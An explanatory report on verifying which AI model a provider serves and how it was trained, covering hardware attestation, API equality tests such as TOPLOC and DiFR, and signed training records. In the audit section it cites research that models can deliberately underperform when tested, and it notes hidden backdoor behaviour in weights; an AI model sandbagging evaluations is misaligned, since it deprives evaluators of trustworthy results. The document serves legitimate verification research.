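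The slowdown can be much larger if the software is set up differently, because the protection mainly delays traffic between the processor and the GPU. The GPU still calculates at nearly full speed, but each exchange with the processor takes slightly longer. Model-serving software normally limits these exchanges by recording the hundreds of operations needed for one token and then starting them all with a single instruction. In one test by McCann-Sayles and Verma, protection increased the running time with recording from 0.445 to 0.494 seconds, or 11%. Without recording, the time rose from 1.589 to 2.114 seconds, or 33%.

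### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices accept nothing else. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs isolate the work, while Google's Titan chip helps protect the startup process. Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

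Evidence for components that could leak user data now comes from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's mistake or dishonesty should not be enough to deceive a phone. Apple also keeps a similar log of all the Google hardware in the system. But a larger system has more components that could fail. Apple said that the Google servers would get their full protections gradually over the summer, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

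Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for Pixel 10 features such as summaries of recordings. MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) reports that phones connect to it using remote attestation. The service runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of it, including the transparency log and the connections from the phone's software to a front-end server and from there to the server that runs the model.

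In this design, the phone depends on the front-end server to connect it to the right model server. PCC also has servers that check other servers for a phone, but Apple has published more for outsiders to inspect. Google describes the outside audit of its design as a first step and plans more attestation to allow deeper independent checks. An audit is useful evidence about the system the auditors saw, while a phone that checks each server gets evidence about the system it is using.

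### A test result tied to a particular model

Knowing which model wrote the summary is useful to the clinic mainly because an independent organization tested that model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the test to the model that users later reach, even if the developer keeps its weights secret and the auditor its test questions.

The developer and auditor each check an enclave's report, then send the enclave encrypted files that only it can open. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, test program and questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. When the model is later deployed, another enclave compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each user receives a signed record linking the model, prompt, answer and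 test result.

As an optional first step for compressed models, the enclave compresses the original itself and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. Users then don't have to repeat the compression to check it, and the developer can keep the original weights secret.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and ran a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared it with a 16-bit version on an ordinary, unprotected GPU:

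| Measure | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The lower scores come mainly from the compressed weights and shorter context, since the same compressed model scored about as well without an enclave. At these speeds, a 300-token summary would take nearly three minutes in the enclave and about a second and a half on the GPU.

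Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their figures show that this ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU, and they expected a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The more recent measurements on protected GPUs suggest that the overhead is even lower.

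McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a later test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, using Tinfoil's hardware. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs, with tools that let an auditor examine the model's internal calculations. Protection increased running time by 33–38%, mostly because the tools prevented the software from using its recorded instructions. This test is much closer to a real audit than one that runs an 8-billion-weight model on a processor, although the account comes from the company that supplied the hardware.

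A signed result is only as informative as the test. If the questions are secret, the patient can't judge whether they are relevant to medical summaries, so she has to trust the auditor's choice. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform when tested, in which case the enclave would correctly record a misleading score. If the hardware works as intended, the enclave does rule out the simpler deception of testing one model and serving another.

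### A known program with an unknown function

Attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to establish what the program does. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that the right program, running on the right hardware, can still contain a flaw or a backdoor.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates the problem using a model of Apple Reference Image, a system that combines signed photographs with PCC. The iPhone's camera sensor signs the raw picture with its own private key, which addresses the assumption that failed in Nikon's camera. The phone then sends the raw picture to PCC, which verifies the signatures, checks whether Apple has revoked anything, converts the picture to a JPEG and obtains a final signature. A revoked camera should therefore be unable to get final signatures for new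 pictures, even if readers' software never checks for revocation.

The server has to see the raw picture to do this. Husain and Nguyen built two small servers, both on an approved list, and sent each one 27 photographs. Both passed the same checks, with accurate hardware reports and no forged signatures, and returned identical JPEGs. But one also kept about 48 KB of data from each picture, enough to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly.

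The researchers acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps anything. They put the dishonest program on the approved list themselves, whereas Apple publishes its programs, so a researcher could in principle find such a function. But someone has to look, and Apple makes that harder than it could be. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple has released only part of the source code, and that outsiders can't rebuild the published programs from it to check that they match. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* makes the same criticism of Meta's comparable system for WhatsApp.

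Dittmar and colleagues also found that the PCC servers they tested accepted a certain access token without a valid signature, although Apple's published code checks the signature. They concluded that the check existed but was not switched on. The flaw did not let anyone use the service without other valid credentials. But a reader of the source code would have misunderstood the running system, even if every measurement in the log was correct.

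The clinic's supplier could avoid some of this by running short, open-source software that anyone can rebuild. Outsiders could then confirm that the program hashes the weights it loads, passes the patient's scan report to the model and signs the answer without altering it. But nobody can read the weights like source code, so a hidden behavior in the model could remain undiscovered even if the weights were public.

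### Who has to be trusted

Several parties could undermine the evidence, and in PCC most of them are Apple:

| Party | What could go wrong | Who it is in PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It certifies a key that isn't inside genuine hardware | Apple; on Google's servers also Google, Intel and Nvidia |
| Operator | It tampers with a machine | Apple or Google |
| Log keeper | It shows different users different logs | Apple |
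| Software publisher | It releases a program with a hidden function | Apple |
| Reviewers | They miss the function or never look | Outside researchers |

*PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, concludes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The criticism is fair if the worry is that Apple itself will cheat, though a dishonest Apple would at least have to leave evidence in the public log. The system gives stronger assurance against a rogue employee or an intruder. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on PCC.

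In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the guarantees of widely used server hardware. Intel and AMD have said they did not design these protections to stop such physical attacks.

Apple, by contrast, expects some attackers to have physical access. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing them, checks the servers again when they reach the data center, and has an outside observer monitor the process. It also routes requests so that an attacker who has taken over one server cannot direct a chosen person's data to it. For the Google servers, Apple says it does not rely solely on the chip makers' isolation technology.

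The chip makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers and wants protection from hackers or other customers, since the cloud provider guards the building and has little reason to attack its own machines. It is much less reassuring when the operator is the party being checked. If the clinic's supplier owns its servers, it has unlimited time alone with them and a financial reason to pass off a cheaper model as the better one. Apple's routing method would not help, because a supplier that wants to deceive every patient doesn't need to target a particular one.

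Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which evidence to trust. If a user requires evidence from every type of hardware, a supplier would have to defeat all of the hardware types to deceive them. But each machine also holds the secret weights and test questions, so one compromised machine is enough to leak them.

A supplier that rents servers from a large cloud company normally has no physical access to them, so it would need that company's help to cheat in this way. With Nitro Enclaves, however, Amazon both designs the protection and runs the data center, so the patient would have to trust Amazon for both.

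## Testing which model an API serves

Most customers of AI companies receive neither a hardware report nor a signed record. They send text through an API, the interface that connects their software to a provider's model, and get text back. If the translation agency, one of these customers, suspects that its provider has switched models, it can examine only the answers, like an investigator examining a photograph without a manifest.

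### Disputes over a model's name

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which publicly ranks models by asking people to choose between pairs of answers. *Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the launch text, which credited the score to "an experimental chat version". In a statement Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta had customized this version to suit human preferences and should have made that clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

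In the comparisons, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. The name was accurate, but a developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one people had voted for.

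A dispute in 2026 concerned the origin of a model from Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Cursor had built it on Kimi, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes. Further training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, so comparing hashes can't reveal that one model was built from another.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the agency's question as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects one set of answers from the API and another from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights on the tester's own computer. The null hypothesis is that each possible answer to the test prompts is as likely to come from the API as from the reference. The test rejects this hypothesis if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

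To measure the difference, the test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates:

distance = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the API set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If an API answer and a reference answer also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

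Even two sets from the same model will differ slightly. To find out how much, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of sets from the reference model and calculated the distance for each pair. If the API's distance is larger than 95% of these, the test rejects the null hypothesis. An API that serves the reference model therefore fails about 5% of the time.

This measure uses only how often each token appears at each position, so two models that combine the same tokens differently could have a distance of zero. Other measures avoid this weakness but need far more answers. One, for example, relies on finding identical answers, which a small sample may not contain.

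In most of their trials, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, had a median of 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking. It varied widely between models:

| Model | Detects a watermark | Detects 4-bit compression | Detects 8-bit compression | False alarms |
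|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test rejected the 8-bit copy no more often than the original. Collecting more answers would improve the odds of detecting an altered model in many cases, but it would cost more.

Replacing the whole model is much easier to detect. In comparisons among 13 models, the test always detected a swap except between some Llama models, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text.

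Models from the same family generally gave similar answers, whatever their size. A short distance to Kimi would therefore be a useful clue in a dispute like the one over Cursor's model. It wouldn't prove that one model came from the other, because two companies might train on similar data.

The reference can also be the same API at an earlier date. The agency could save several hundred answers when it signs its contract and repeat the prompts when the translations seem to get worse. This works even if the provider keeps the model's weights secret, but it shows only that something changed, which could be the model or just its standing instructions.

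### From 31 endpoints to the resellers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. An endpoint passed if it matched the published weights at either of two common levels of precision. Eleven failed. The researchers set a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would explain very few of these failures.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and several of Amazon's failed too. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity may still have been serving Meta's model, because its answers varied less than the original's, which different sampling settings can cause. The test measures the size of a difference but can't identify the cause.

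All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although it was one of only two companies to disclose changes that could affect the answers. It had said it used compression, so a pass may only mean that the change was too small to detect. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that none of the companies knew of the results before publication.

The tests cost less than a dollar each, cheap enough for many customers to repeat. The results are now out of date because providers often change their software and models.

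More recent audits have focused on resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Its researchers identified models by their characteristic answers, then applied Model Equality Testing to eight configurations from three services. The results of the two methods broadly agreed. For example, one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test would not prove a service is honest.

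A reseller's customers can use the official API as a reference, so they don't need the weights. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the limits of a model's knowledge. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. This is much better than the 2024 test's result, but it is for swaps between commercial models, which are easier to detect than light compression. The method also can't help a customer who suspects the official provider.

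### How a provider could avoid detection

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such tests work when the provider is trying to pass them. Asking a model its name was the least reliable test. Other models often identified themselves as Llama when a hidden instruction told them to, and even without that instruction, models could rarely give their size or say whether they had been compressed.

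Trained text classifiers did no better. When Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish a model from its own 8-bit copies, their accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such classifiers can identify which of several different models wrote a text about 98% of the time.

Standard benchmarks also fail to detect compression. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a compressed copy scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

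Model Equality Testing lets customers use their own prompts, which are harder to recognize as tests. But it usually sends each prompt several times, and a provider could look for that pattern. A provider could also mix honest and dishonest answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of an 8-bit copy, the test rejected the mixture about as often as it would reject an honest provider.

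Newer methods deal with mixtures by looking for unusual individual answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that an honest change, such as a new temperature (the setting that controls randomness), shifts all the answers slightly. Partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged but adds a few that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The paper reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries while controlling false alarms across honest providers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to identify the substitute and estimate its share of the traffic.

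Providers can also adapt to audits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a study that fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the answers auditors look for. This resembles forging a watermark and is a particular problem for audits that use a fixed, public set of questions. A provider may also serve the right model but have it do less reasoning than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to test a model's reasoning effort.

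Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, provide stronger evidence of which model is running than text does. But the tester needs the model's weights to calculate the correct values, and the provider has to reveal the values its API produced. Four of the 11 providers surveyed in March 2025 revealed none. The researchers concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider and saw more promise in hardware attestation.

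### Moonshot's checks of its own model

Moonshot AI has a different reason for testing. Other companies run its Kimi models, and when one runs them badly, users may blame Kimi. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* therefore publishes comparisons of these companies' APIs with Moonshot's own.

The check concentrates on tool calls, in which a model asks other software to do something, such as run a search. Moonshot sends each company the same 4,000 requests and asks two questions:

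- Does the model call a tool in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's API? The score, called F1, falls both for missing calls and for extra ones.
- Are the calls in the correct format, so that the other software can read them?

Kimi's answers vary, so even repeated runs of the official API do not match perfectly. In the November 2025 test of a version called K2 Thinking, those runs scored an average of 76% on the first measure, and Moonshot accepted anything above 73%. Of the companies tested, NovitaAI fell just short at 72%, and Chutes scored 68%. Nebius scored 51% on an older version, for which the threshold was 80%.

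Format errors were more common. On the older version, Together's calls were correct 72% of the time, compared with 100% for Moonshot's API. However, vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models, scored 76% and 73%, so companies with similar scores may have been using similar software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces problems with running Kimi on vLLM partly to outdated chat templates, which convert a conversation into the model's input format. Moonshot recommends updating the software and forcing the output into the correct format.

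Moonshot later replaced this check with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the poor scores users had reported came from incorrect sampling settings. The new version first checks those settings, then tests tool calls, image reading, programming and long mathematical answers, which can reveal compression that doesn't show in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company also gives providers early access to new models so they can fix mistakes before customers see them.

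These checks help customers choose a provider, since a faulty copy of the right model can be as bad as the wrong model. But Moonshot competes with the companies it tests and uses its own service as the standard. It has published half of the tool-call requests, which lets others repeat part of the test but could also let a dishonest provider recognize them and treat them differently.

### Repeating part of the calculation

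A checker who has the weights can learn more by running the model again, but rounding makes exact comparison unreliable. Cai and colleagues compared several APIs with their own copies of two models, with randomness turned off, and none of the answers to 100 prompts matched exactly. A practical check therefore has to accept small differences while rejecting large ones.

A model normally writes an answer one token at a time, but a checker already has the finished answer and can feed it through the model all at once. According to *DiFR*, this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

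In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small sample of the numbers the model calculates on the way to its answer. After every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The record of a 300-token scan summary would take about 2.5 KB. Saving all the values in that layer for a small Llama model would take about 1,000 times as much space.

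The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which sets its approximate size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The checker recalculates the values and counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. If more than 38 do, the answer fails. Where the exponents agree, the checker also limits how much the digits can differ.

The researchers chose these limits by measuring how much the results vary when the provider is honest. Across different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model. There were no false alarms or missed changes in these tests.

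Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect too. The record also doesn't show that the claimed model wrote the answer, because a provider could have a cheaper model write the text and then run the claimed model over it once to produce valid records. That single pass takes less computation than writing the answer with the claimed model.

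### Using the same random numbers

*DiFR* closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. A common sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce them and should nearly always pick the same token.

Suppose the checker's totals are 8.31 for "doctor" and 8.30 for "physician", and the provider's answer has "physician". Rounding could easily explain the 0.01 difference, but it would be a very unlikely explanation if the total for "physician" were 5.30. The method, Token-DiFR, averages these differences over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest, and the provider only has to store the answer and seed.

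In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. Given one set of tokens from the honest model and one from the compressed model, the score ranked them correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For one model running on mixed types of GPU, the basic method could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature even with 10,000 tokens.

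That last result depended on which variation the researchers accepted as legitimate. They set the limits using several GPU types, but left out one widely used program because its differences from the reference were as large as those caused by compression. Someone has to decide whether such a program counts as running the same model, because this can't be determined by a statistical test.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values as TOPLOC does and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. It uses 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, but it can't show which model wrote the answer either.

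| Method | What the checker needs | What the provider must do | Extra data per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a reference | Nothing | None |
| TOPLOC | The weights | Save internal values | About 8 bytes |
| Token-DiFR | The weights | Share its sampling method and seed | None |
| Activation-DiFR | The weights | Save internal values | Usually under 1 byte, more on mixed hardware |

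With randomness turned off, Token-DiFR needs no seed, so customers can already use it without the provider's help. In November 2025, the researchers tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the published model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older chat template, which probably explained much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the genuine model only when a customer turns randomness off.

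Honest providers could also use these methods to find bugs in their own services. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug, undetected for weeks, had stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and led to errors such as Thai characters in English answers. Anthropic could run such a check on its own traffic, but outsiders could not because the check needs the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

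### Probabilities instead of signatures

These tests resemble the detectors that look for traces of AI generation in pictures. Both can work without a signed record, but they can be wrong. A person testing an API can request more answers until the evidence is strong enough, while a picture analyst may have only one file.

Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If the agency tests its provider every month at the usual 5% significance level and nothing changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A 1% level reduces this to 11% but makes real changes easier to miss. The agency should treat a failed test as a reason to collect more answers before it accuses the provider.

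The patient has a harder problem, because an audit of the clinic's supplier tests the answers the supplier gave during the audit, not the summary on her phone. Token-DiFR could test that summary if the supplier used a public model and recorded the prompt and seed. The summary's 300 tokens would be just enough to detect 4-bit compression, but probably not a subtler change. An audit would be more useful to the clinic, which could use it to challenge a false model name in the signed summaries.

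## Signed records of a training run

The school wants to know how the developer trained its tutoring program, but testing a model's answers reveals little about its training. Intel Labs designed Atlas, a research system, to record training as it happens. Atlas combines C2PA manifests, trusted execution environments and a transparency log so that each step in a model's development leaves a signed record that outsiders can check (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025).

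### One fine-tuning run

Suppose the tutoring company rents a cloud server and fine-tunes a public model on a collection of school lessons. With Atlas, the run would go like this:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes the public model, the lessons and the training settings. It looks up each one in the log to check who signed it, whether the hash is the expected one, and how it was made.
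2. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment. In the prototype, this is a virtual machine that an Intel processor isolates, and the hardware measures the software it loads.
3. During training, the client tracks changes to the weights and settings.
4. When training ends, the client hashes the new model. It then signs a record of the inputs, the output and the hardware's measurements with a key generated in the trusted environment.
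5. The client sends the record to the transparency log, which is an extended version of Sigstore's.

Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If someone replaced the record for the lessons, its hash would no longer match the one in the fine-tuning record. They would have to rewrite the fine-tuning record too, along with every later record that depends on it, and the log would expose the changes. An auditor can therefore start with the finished model and work backward through the records.

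Atlas records a training run in C2PA manifests that list datasets as ingredients, much as C2PA's machine-learning guidance recommends. Under that guidance, the developer writes the manifest. Atlas instead collects the information from the system that does the training, which makes the information harder to misreport.

### Tests on two small models

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mainly from writing manifests. Reusing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut checking time by up to 50% compared with an unoptimized version of Atlas. The researchers call the tests preliminary and don't give the running times behind either percentage.

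This is a long way from training a frontier model. *Atlas* describes large-scale training as spread across many data centers, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) puts the length of a frontier run at days to months. GPUs or similar chips do nearly all the calculation in such a run. Atlas protects data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, but its hardware evidence doesn't cover the calculations on the GPU. It also can't yet coordinate several trusted environments, which would have to check one another and agree on the state of the model.

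Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also list older supercomputers, whose scheduling software often lacks the necessary monitoring, systems that combine several models, and federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without pooling their data. In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) work on federated learning because a dishonest participant could otherwise depart from the agreed training procedure undetected.

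### Who could still cheat

Atlas's threat model includes dishonest cloud providers, sites that distribute models, and companies that make them. A cloud provider might skip part of the training to save money, and the tutoring company might leave something out of its declared data. Atlas treats the people who check the records and the operator of the transparency log as trusted.

Trusting the log's operator is awkward, because Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors to run some of the logs. The log also holds the expected hashes that everyone else checks against. If the tutoring company ran the log, the school would be relying on the company it wanted to check, so an independent operator would be much better.

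The design also assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known vulnerabilities. It excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap, because the cloud provider is one of the possible attackers and has physical access to the machines.

### Attesting particular claims

A school may care more about one claim on a model card than about the model's full history. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted execution environments to back up such claims. One environment computes statistics about a dataset, such as the proportion of women in it. Others train the model, measure its accuracy, or produce individual answers. Each signs a statement that identifies the files by their hashes.

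A reader can link the statements by matching their hashes. If the statistics and the training statement refer to the same dataset, and the accuracy test was run on the resulting model, the reader knows that the statistics describe the data the tested model learned from. The company doesn't have to reveal the data or the weights.

The measured costs, compared with running the same work in a trusted environment without these statements, were:

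| Task | Time without attestation | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an income classifier (12,290 weights) | 11 seconds | 0.035 seconds | 0.32% |
| Train a face classifier (14.7 million weights) | 10.7 hours | 1.4 seconds | Under 0.01% |
| Train a film-review classifier (2 million weights) | 59 hours | 0.12 seconds | Under 0.01% |
| Test the income classifier | 9.7 seconds | 0.034 seconds | 0.35% |
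| Produce one answer with the income classifier | 0.00075 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 3,955% |

The hardware takes about 15 to 32 milliseconds to sign a statement, whatever the task. That is negligible compared with hours of training, but far longer than a small model takes to produce one answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, and that this key then sign each answer. For the income classifier, this reduced the added time to less than a millisecond.

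The test machine used no GPU, so training a model with only two million weights took 59 hours. The low percentages are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could train a large model this way.

Laminator can attest to anything a Python script can compute. That would include whether a given set of pupils' messages appears word for word in the training data. This is more useful to the school than a list of hashes, but it wouldn't catch messages the company had reworded. The result also depends on the script being correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about any one person. Laminator can confirm that the developer ran the method's code, but not that the code implements the method correctly.

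### Adding a GPU

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU that both supply hardware evidence. It also addresses a weakness it identifies in Atlas, which hashes a dataset as a whole file. Training programs often leave large datasets on an ordinary disk and read records in random order, so whoever controls the disk could change a record after Atlas hashes the dataset but before the program reads that record.

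PAL*M instead hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 101. The product is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone replaces the last record and its hash becomes 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 19. The prime PAL*M uses has 2,048 bits. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records on the disk changes the result.

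This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. It lengthened the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, from 401 to 425 minutes. For fine-tuning three models with up to 8 billion weights, the reported overhead was at most 2.27%. The total overhead was 42.5% for computing statistics about a dataset, which involves so little work per record that hashing took up a large part of the time. As with Laminator, these figures exclude the overhead of the trusted environment itself, which was less than 10% for models such as Llama 2, according to a study cited in *Atlas*.

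PAL*M closes Atlas's GPU gap, but only for a single machine. For distributed training, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data and an auditor could combine the hashes. They leave open how to check all that evidence and what to do if some machines are corrupt.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses no special hardware, which allowed tests on larger training runs. An obfuscated program signs a chained record of every update to the weights, and spot checks repeat some of the updates. Training a model with 2 billion weights took up to 19% longer. The signatures are secure only if the trainer cannot copy or alter the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machine.

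### Changes while the code is running

These systems cannot prove that given code ran on given data if someone interferes with the software after the hardware has measured it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that flaws allowing such interference are common in widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch. An attacker who exploited one could substitute different weights after the program had hashed the right ones, and the evidence would look the same.

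The EVOLVE system adds a monitor inside the protected virtual machine. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that it has to go through the monitor whenever it writes to memory outside its temporary workspace or jumps to an address computed at run time. If the wrong part of the program tries to change an output, the monitor changes a marker from 1 to 0. The hardware then signs the marker together with hashes of the input and output.

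So far, EVOLVE covers answering requests but not training. On average, it made a small neural network take 2.13 times as long per request, and a decision tree, a simpler kind of model, 1.07 times as long. A slowdown like the neural network's would be very expensive over months of training.

### Tools and deployments

Intel Labs has released part of Atlas as a free command-line tool. Its *Atlas CLI* page for version 0.3.0 describes the code as unstable and not meant for production. The tool can store its records in Sigstore's log and supports OpenSSF's model signatures, but hardware attestation is optional.

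Without that option, Atlas loses much of its advantage. *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, describes a workflow in which the tool writes the manifest after fine-tuning has finished. In the examples for its underlying library, *atlas-c2pa-lib* (2025), the developer enters the hashes of the model and dataset as text. A manifest made that way is a signed claim about the training, like any other C2PA manifest.

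Other projects make such records easier to produce. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes an open-source training platform that hashes the files and automatically compiles and signs a list of a model's components. EQTY Lab sells a product called Verifiable Compute, which, according to AIwire (2024), uses Nvidia and Intel hardware to record all the data and code in training and inference. EQTY Lab later announced its deployment on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This is the company's own claim, and deployment doesn't show that any developer has given outsiders a training record to check. No frontier developer seems to have published one.

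The closest system in everyday use is probably Google's, which analyzes data from people's phones. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how the Gboard keyboard app uses it to find new words that people type. Phones encrypt the data before uploading it and specify which processing steps may decrypt it. A key service in a trusted execution environment releases the keys only to those steps, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, and phones can check the service's code against a public log. The system analyzes data rather than training models, although the same framework can be used for training. It also restricts in advance what a company can do with data, whereas a training record can only document what the company did.

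### When the data's label is wrong

If the tutoring company's file of "school lessons" also contains pupils' messages, Atlas will still record the file's hash correctly and link it to the finished model. It will do the same for data that someone poisoned before the first record was made.

The company itself may not know where its training data came from or how it is licensed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections of training data. The paper argues that verifying training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Laminator leaves this to outside certifiers, who would examine a dataset and sign a statement about its origin or quality. That can work for a standard public dataset, but for a private collection, a certifier would need access to the data and enough time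 to look through it.

### Training outside the record

Atlas claims in its security analysis that its log makes undeclared dependencies and deliberate omissions detectable. This is plausible for steps between one recorded version of a model and the next. If the tutoring company secretly trained the model further after the recorded run, the released weights would have a different hash from the one in the log. An auditor who knows the starting weights and has a record of every step up to the release can rule out hidden training in between. But a fine-tuning record starts with somebody else's finished model, which may have no records.

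The log cannot reveal a separate run that nobody recorded. Suppose the company had trained another model on the pupils' messages and used it to write some of the "lessons". Every record of the official run would be accurate, yet the messages would still have influenced the tutoring program.

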